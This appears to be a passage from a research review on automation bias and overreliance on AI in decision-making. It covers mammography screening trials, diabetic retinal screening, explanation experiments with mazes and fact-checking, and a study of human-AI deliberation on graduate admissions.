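Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark about making their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. They screen people with diabetes for retinal damage, using ten photographs per patient, while the patients wait at the hospital for their results. An AI labels each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many signs of damage it detects.

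When the AI labelled every photograph green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. But the AI detects only two signs of diabetic eye disease, and one doctor described a large tumour in a photograph labelled green.

The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the labels until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. Three thought that hiding the labels, along with the prototype's other safeguards, would make them more accurate but slower. The other three doubted that their diagnoses could become more accurate. One chief physician called the new workflow "the optimal way to do it" for someone with "all the time in the world", but said that in practice "efficiency is king today".

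She objected that she would have to study every photograph afresh. For a patient whose photographs are all green, going from 5 to 15 seconds on each would add about 100 seconds. Four of the six doctors didn't mind losing the labels, mostly because they ignored them or looked at them only after examining the photographs. The rule would therefore add the most time for the doctors who depended on the labels, the same doctors it is meant to protect.

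Four of the doctors preferred another part of the prototype, an alert that appeared when they had found nothing but the AI had detected something. They thought it would help them catch details they had missed when tired. The alert still takes extra time, because the doctor must examine the photographs without labels before the software can detect a disagreement. Some also disliked being corrected by a weaker system, which one compared to a janitor lecturing an executive.

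Bach and colleagues suggest using such safeguards periodically instead of for every patient. If the software hid the labels for one patient in ten, the extra work would average at most about 10 seconds per patient. The clinic could then compare the diagnoses made without labels with the rest, to see whether doctors miss more when every photograph is labelled green.

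## AI in the double reading of mammograms

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a meeting or an arbiter settles doubtful cases. Programmes built this structure to catch human mistakes. Researchers have since tried AI in almost every role in it.

In Germany's mammography screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they still have a suspicion after the discussion, they recall the woman for ultrasound or other tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women, some screened with AI and some without. Radiologists discussed 54,337 of these women at consensus conferences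 and recalled 19,330, of whom 2,881 had cancer.

In double reading, one suspicious radiologist is enough to keep a case open, whereas the EU's rule for face matches requires both people to agree before anyone acts. Keeping these cases open catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms, many of which the conference removes. The two readings are not always independent. In Britain the second reader sometimes knows the first one's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

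### How wrong AI ratings affect readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

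| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the AI was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Over all 40 mammograms, accuracy works out to about 62%, 64% and 71% for the three groups, from least to most experienced. Copying every AI rating would have been 70% accurate, so only the most experienced radiologists did as well.

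All the radiologists saw the AI's ratings, so the experiment had no unaided baseline. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI as a baseline, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

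False marks did not have the same effect. In 14 healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Nothing prompts readers to look closer at an unmarked tumour, just as nothing announced the events in the flight simulator. Eye trackers recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 a second against 0.47.

Another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern in both sets of cases. No group read the images twice without AI, so the experiment can't rule this out.

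Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested whether a second reader and a consensus discussion would protect against overreliance on AI. Three radiologists completed the whole procedure for 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. The procedure with AI missed 39 cancers that had been caught without it, and caught 16 that had been missed.

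After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. About a third of the readings changed to negative were of cancers. The second reader and the discussion could not fully correct these errors because everyone involved had seen the same AI output.

The experiment also left room for a large gain in specificity, because the high proportion of cancers had made the radiologists far more suspicious than usual. The radiologists who originally screened these women had cleared 98% of the healthy ones, so in ordinary screening an AI could remove few further false alarms to compensate for lost cancer detections.

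Although some experiments found harm from AI, radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with an AI than without it. Whether screening as a whole benefits depends on how often real systems make mistakes and how the programme is organised to use those systems.

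### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on that question comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see every examination's score while reading, without having to make their own judgment first. If the score was 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

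Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
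| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Both groups had the same false-positive rate, about 1.5% of healthy women. AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

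Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even when the number of interval cancers falls only slightly. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra detections were probably tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Early detection can save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second.

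MASAI removed the second reader from examinations with low AI scores, where overreliance could do the most damage. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the images, and that radiologist could see the score. If radiologists had trusted low scores far too much, interval cancers should have become noticeably more common, but they did not. The arrangement therefore kept enough of the AI's accuracy to find more cancers with less work.

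The trial doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrongly low score, or whether they would have caught more cancers if the software had hidden the score. The two groups differed in the number of readers, the scores and the marks. To isolate overreliance, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI and number of readers and vary only one part of the process, such as whether the score appeared before or after the radiologist's verdict.

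### An alert after the verdict

In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist read the images before the software showed any warning. If the radiologist called them unsuspicious but the AI rated them highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. This judge-first order prompts a second look only at selected disagreements.

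Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened women with and without an AI viewer that included a safety net. At least one of the two readers used the viewer for 260,739 women, and another 201,079 were screened without it.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
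| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists in PRAIM accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, while the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment switched to the AI's answer in only about 5% of disagreements. Accepting an alert was a smaller step than switching answers, because it sent the case to colleagues instead of settling it. Those colleagues cleared half of the accepted cases. Of the women they recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

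The paper describes the 204 cancers as ones radiologists would otherwise have missed. This description may be slightly too strong, since the published counts do not show whether the other reader had already flagged some of them.

Radiologists dismissed the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, so each dismissal could be a good decision or a case of underreliance. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for later cancers over two to three years of follow-up.

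After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% more. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group's recall rate was higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

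The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Their worklists showed which examinations the AI had tagged as "normal", and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, the control group contained a disproportionate share of the cancers. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to comparisons in which the same radiologists, reading examinations with the same kind of AI prediction, sometimes used the AI viewer and sometimes did not. A check for remaining bias found none, but it could have missed a bias of around 10%. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

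### The tag that says "normal"

PRAIM's other feature showed radiologists the AI's opinion before they read the images. The software tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have been less careful with tagged examinations, or the images may have been easier to read.

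The AI also assessed the control group's examinations, which allows a rough test of whether radiologists relied too much on its "normal" tag. Among examinations the AI classified as normal, screening found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 women in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. Overreliance on the tag could explain the difference, but it is based on only 45 cancers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the groups were not randomized. Radiologists in the AI group also sent 5.2% of these examinations to a conference, against 5.1% in the control group, so they don't seem to have become less suspicious overall.

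Overruling the AI's "normal" tag rarely led to a cancer diagnosis. Conferences in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found, so overruling the tag was worthwhile only if missing a cancer does more than 94 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

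### What consensus meetings do with the AI's flags

Radiologists in consensus meetings can lose some of the AI's benefit by being too sceptical of its flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately. In the meetings, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone.

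Every 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to 46 recalls and about ten detected cancers, while every 1,000 from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five cancers. This suggests that the radiologists in the meetings underrated the AI, but they may have picked out the few AI flags that were clearly worrying and correctly dismissed the rest. The number of dismissed women who later developed cancer would show which explanation is right.

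In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the second reader's verdict with a Google AI's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sent cases that both readers wanted to recall. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the original reading by two humans and some from the reading by a human and the AI. They looked at the images before seeing the earlier verdicts or the AI's marks.

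| | Two people: before → after arbitration | Person and AI: before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the programme could have used the AI to catch about a third of the cancers that were originally found only later. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The two arrangements had similar final results, but the AI reduced estimated reading time by about 40%, even after accounting for 53% more arbitrations.

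The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, an overreliance rate of about 26%. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, so they avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. This is a good tradeoff if a missed chance of early diagnosis does less than 25 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall.

Some of the 93 dismissals were more reasonable than they look. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of the cases. In 36 of those, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had nothing useful to look at. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also marked healthy tissue. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbiters, unlike the AI, could compare with the new ones. Warren and colleagues suggest reducing false marks and adding a label for the type of abnormality and a confidence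 value for each mark.

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on this arrangement for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists did not see the AI's results until the consensus conference, so its failure to flag a cancer could not make them less careful in their first reading. The AI sent 861 extra cases to conferences, which led to 149 more recalls and raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115.

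That protection required sending 61% more cases to conference. The benefit is also uncertain, because nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive tumours of a lower-risk type and the tenth had not spread beyond the milk ducts. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, which shows the value of keeping readers who have not seen the AI's result.

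None of these studies of consensus meetings randomly varied what readers knew about the AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, with four radiologists acting as second readers for 220 women. The radiologists saw marks from a first reader, who was either an AI or a person, and were told which for a random half of the cases. They corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew, and in 13.6% when they did not.

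Second readers were more likely to reach the right answer when the first reading came from the AI than when an equally accurate one came from a human, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI had raised more false alarms than the human first readers. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked. In six of those cases they didn't know the marks were the AI's, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. Most of the 13 were small or subtle tumours, which a second reader could easily doubt whoever had marked them.

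## Advice that is easier to check

Arbiters in the London screening study dismissed some of the AI's correct recalls when its marks pointed to the wrong part of the image. A pause or another reader would not have fixed that. The main alternative to friction is to make advice easier to check, so that people can find a mistake without solving the whole problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues for this with an economic account of reliance and tests it on people solving mazes.

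### Effort and reward

On this account, overreliance is partly a choice, though seldom a conscious one. Someone who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it unchecked. The first two take effort, while accepting the advice takes almost none but is sometimes a mistake. People weigh the effort against the reward for being right, which would explain why few people send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email.

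A simple inequality expresses the idea. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of checks that lead to the right answer, and *R* the value of a right answer. Checking is worthwhile when:

R(k − a) > effort of checking

A perfect check is therefore worth *R* times the AI's error rate. If an AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, a check is worth only a tenth as much, so people have less reason to check even though checking is no harder.

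The same quantities show how friction differs from easier checking. If people check a share *v* of recommendations and accept the rest, then:

accuracy = a + v(k − a)

Friction raises *v*, which improves accuracy only if people's checks are more reliable than the AI. Easier checking raises *k*, which improves accuracy no matter how good the AI is. The example in the table assumes two possible answers, an AI that is right 80% of the time, and checks that are equally reliable for right and wrong advice.

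| | Advice checked | Checks that are right | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 70% | 65% | 15% | 75% |
| More friction | 80% | 70% | 44% | 24% | 72% |
| Easier checking | 50% | 90% | 55% | 5% | 85% |

Friction cuts overreliance by twice as much as easier checking does, yet accuracy falls because people also reject more good advice.

### The maze experiments

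Participants saw a maze with four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the route, without solving the maze.

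The five studies involved 731 people in total. Some of the later studies also reused groups from earlier ones for comparison.

| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze, and whether people saw the highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted route or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
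| 3 | 31 | A line that stopped at the wall, or turned blue after it | Overreliance was lowest with the blue line, at zero |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of maze and form of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and for highlighted routes |

The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side. When people saw only a suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route made no measurable difference in small mazes, which people could solve about as easily as they could follow the line. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too, but did not find one. Written directions, which people had to trace onto the maze step by step, worked no better than no explanation.

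The bonuses fit the inequality well. A perfect check of an 80% accurate AI raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, so it was worth 10 cents a maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents buys 30 seconds of work and a fifth of a cent buys less than one second. In the fifth study, people chose between a suggestion alone for full pay and one with an explanation for less. They valued a highlighted route at about 2 cents more per maze than written directions.

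The zero in the third study comes from only 15 people, so as many as 18% of users could still accept a wrong exit at least once. The design also needs software that can locate the AI's mistake to colour the line, and such software could withhold the suggestion instead. Finding mistakes this way is realistic where a simple program can test the AI's output, for example by looking up whether a cited document exists, but much less realistic for a diagnosis.

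Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure underreliance. But in an unplanned analysis, they found that people with the highlighted route were more accurate overall in the largest mazes. These people must therefore have gained more accuracy by catching mistakes than they lost by rejecting any good advice.

Mazes suit this approach unusually well because an unbroken route to an exit, unlike most explanations of an AI's prediction, proves that the answer is right.

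### Why explanations often fail

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the tasks. To judge an AI's argument about a reading passage, for example, a person still has to read the passage. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the effort from the nature of the tasks rather than measuring it.

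Some evidence also supports Buçinca and colleagues' idea that an explanation can serve merely as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. But in the mazes, overreliance was about the same with written directions as without them.

An explanation may also give doctors information about the AI when they need information about the patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. They assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions, three of which came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts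 of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another model diagnosed heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

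| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but this may be due to chance. The data are compatible with heatmaps having any effect from a 2.7-point drop in accuracy to a 7.2-point gain.

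To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to know that it shows what the AI used, notice that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then diagnose the patient without the AI's help. Unlike a route through a wall in the mazes, a diagnosis made for a poor reason can still be correct, since an 80-year-old with thin bones may well have pneumonia.

Heatmaps added little in a smaller experiment too. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

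### Evidence without a verdict

If explanations mislead people when the AI is wrong, a designer could show the information the AI found without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, and could search the web themselves. An AI fact-checker also searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

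The AI fact-checker was 87.7% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. It checked each sentence repeatedly, and its confidence was the share of checks that reached the same verdict. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so they were good candidates for human review.

Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows rates of overreliance and underreliance calculated from the published accuracy figures. The rates for people who saw no verdict are only a baseline.

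| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 38.5% | 28.7% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 36.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | About 55% | 14% | 69.8% |

Quotations selected by the AI helped people when its verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than unaided workers. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference in either case, so it seems to have mattered that the AI picked out the relevant passages.

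The evidence for an overall advantage of quotations is weaker. Workers who saw them were significantly more accurate than unaided workers, but not than those who saw everything. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. Even if none of them affected accuracy, chance would produce at least one difference this convincing nearly one time in five.

Whether to hide the verdict also depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with the full output, quotations alone reduced overreliance by about 19 points and raised underreliance by about 7. For an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, this is worthwhile because the reduction only needs to be about 1.5 times as large as the increase. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, showing the verdict would be better once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where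 some of the fuller forms of help did better than quotations on sentences the AI was more confident about.

The benefit disappeared as the workers became better fact-checkers through a few rounds of experiments and some fact-checking for other teams. By the last round, unaided workers judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

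This matters for the paper's most striking result. When the AI settled the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of workers with quotations settled the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Unaided workers in the same arrangement reached 89.3%, but that was in the first round. In the last round they reached 90.3%, against 90.5% for workers with quotations. Most of the gain over the AI therefore came from dividing the work. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look better than it is. The gain may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points, since people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items.

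Bonuses did not help here, although they had in the mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On sentences the AI got wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided workers with the same offer. The target may have seemed out of reach to people who were averaging about 70% on these sentences. It is also possible that they tried harder but couldn't find the flaw in a plausible argument through effort alone.

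### Reasons longer than the task

Some explanations take longer to read than the task takes to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. The guidelines they had read defined effective praise as crediting a student's effort rather than their ability. GPT-4 labelled each message and got 16 of every 20 right. Some versions of the task added a written reason for the label, highlighted the key words in the message, or did both.

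| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reason | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlighting and written reason | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasons significantly raised overreliance, by about six points, and significantly lowered underreliance, by about three. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Always accepting the label would have been 80% accurate.

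People took 6 or 7 seconds per message without explanations and 10 to 13 seconds with them. The cost-benefit account correctly predicts that explanations won't reduce overreliance in a task this quick. But it doesn't predict the six-point rise in overreliance, which suggests that the explanations persuaded people without helping them check the advice. Because the AI was usually right, this rise lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points, while the fall in underreliance raised it by about 2.5.

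The trained tutors were warier of the AI than the others. When shown only its labels, they accepted 66% of the wrong labels, compared with 76% for the others, but also rejected more of the correct ones (21%, compared with 13%). The training had not made them better judges, since the two groups were about equally accurate without AI.

### Choosing which reasons to show

Many AI systems give no reasons, but a language model can supply them afterwards. In *From Text to Trust*, GPT-4 commented on how each fact about a person might have contributed to another AI's prediction of their income or whether they would reoffend. The researchers showed these comments all at once or one at a time in random order. Among 134 people predicting income and 150 predicting reoffending, neither way of showing the comments significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance compared with showing the prediction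 alone.

The comments were poorly suited to checking the AI's predictions. GPT-4 had no information about how the other AI had reached its prediction, and it was instructed to explain how the facts supported that prediction, whether or not it was correct. The instructions described the study's aim as "enhancing human trust in AI system advice". Some comments still gave evidence against the prediction, such as noting that a person predicted to earn a high income had little education.

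The researchers then had software choose the comments. It first set a target answer by combining the AI's prediction with the answer a person would probably have given alone. Using data on how earlier participants had reacted, it scored each comment by how much it would move someone towards that target:

score = log(chance of the target answer after the comment / chance before it)

A positive score means the comment should help. The software also planned for comments that might follow, and stopped when no further comment seemed likely to help.

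In a second experiment, 447 people predicted income and 397 predicted reoffending. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, the chosen comments significantly reduced overreliance on both tasks but did not significantly change underreliance. Accuracy rose significantly for income. For reoffending, accuracy was higher with the chosen comments than with the other ways of showing comments, but the paper reports no significant gain over the AI's prediction alone.

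This method steers people more than it helps them check the advice. When the target matched the AI's income prediction, 66% of the opening comments supported the prediction, compared with 5% when it didn't. The software might mention a professional job to support a prediction of high income, or a divorce to undermine it. People saw whichever facts would lead them to the target, so a wrong target would mislead them just as effectively. *From Text to Trust* warns that someone who controlled the target could push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

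### Easier checking and friction compared

Several of these studies measured both kinds of error, so their results can stand beside those for friction.

| Change to the design | Task | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a forcing function | Meal photographs | −16 points | About +5 points |
| Having people judge first | Animal X-rays | −4 points | +2 points |
| Showing quotations instead of nothing | Uncertain sentences | −2.5 points | −8 points |
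| Showing quotations instead of the full output | Uncertain sentences | About −19 points | About +7 points |
| Adding written reasons | Tutors' praise | +6 points | −3 points |
| Adding chosen comments | Income and reoffending | Significant fall | No significant change |

Both times, friction reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Quotations reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance, but only compared with no help at all. If a designer who already shows verdicts decides to hide them, overreliance falls by about three points for each point that underreliance rises. The ratio was about the same for forcing functions in the meal task.

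Every form of help slowed Jain's fact-checkers down. Quotations slowed them more than some of the versions that included a verdict, perhaps because people followed the links. An organisation that chooses evidence over a forced pause can therefore still expect slower decisions, though people spend the extra time reading something relevant.

De Jong and colleagues' work on routes and proofreading is still the closest test of one approach against the other. In that work, full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones.

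## Discussion with an AI and debate between two AIs

People usually have to accept or reject an AI's answer as a whole, even if they agree with only some of its reasons. Two other arrangements ask people to weigh arguments. In the first, a person discusses a case with the AI point by point. In the second, a person reads two AIs' arguments for opposite answers and decides which is right.

### Discussing a case point by point

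In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried the point-by-point approach on graduate admissions. Participants saw ten facts about an applicant, such as grades, major and the strength of the recommendation letters, and predicted whether a university would admit the applicant. They set a slider for each fact to show how much they thought it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then displayed its own figure for each fact, pointed out the largest disagreements and asked for the person's reasons. The person could argue, ask a question, move a slider or go on to the next fact.

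The AI combined a simple statistical model with GPT-3.5. The model, trained on 70 invented applications, made the predictions, and a method called SHAP calculated how much each fact in an application contributed to the prediction. GPT-3.5 handled the conversation but had to take its evidence from the model and its data, which left it less room to invent any. For example, one participant wrote that "3.16 isn't a bad GPA". GPT-3.5 would identify this as a claim about the distribution of applicants' grades, ordinary program code would look up where 3.16 falls in that distribution, and GPT-3.5 would write a reply consistent with the result.

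The AI's figures could also change during the discussion. GPT-3.5 scored the strength of the person's argument, *S*, from 0 to 1, and the statistical model had an uncertainty, *U*, on the same scale:

new AI figure = ((1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure) / (1 − U + S)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.6, the AI's estimate falls to about +5. *S* reflects how well someone argues, so an articulate person can move the AI away from a correct estimate.

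In the experiment, 153 people who had attended or been admitted to American graduate schools each judged the same four applicants. Ma and colleagues chose hard cases, on which the model was 50% accurate, compared with 80% on ordinary cases. Of the participants, 54 worked alone, 51 made a prediction and then saw the AI's prediction with its figures, and 48 used the discussion system.

| | AI with explanation | AI with discussion |
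|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Every difference except the one in underreliance was statistically significant. The accuracy of people working alone fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

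People were better at choosing when to follow the AI when they discussed the cases than when they were given explanations. With discussion, they accepted 47% of its wrong predictions, compared with 65% with explanations, and 68% of its right predictions, compared with 71%.

The break-even ratio for an AI that is right half the time is 1, and the discussion removed six points of overreliance for each point of underreliance it added. At that rate, it would still improve accuracy with an AI that was right up to 86% of the time. But the rise in underreliance is uncertain. The published spread of scores is compatible with an increase of about 14 points, in which case the discussion would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right 56% of the time. Only two of the four recommendations were wrong, so the result may also depend on peculiarities of those two applicants. Ma and colleagues warn that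 the result may not hold for easier cases.

People in both AI groups made their own judgment first, so that step cannot explain the difference between the groups. But only the discussion group had to give an opinion on every fact, and explaining their reasons may have helped them as much as the argument that followed. The conversations were short, with a median of two rounds per case.

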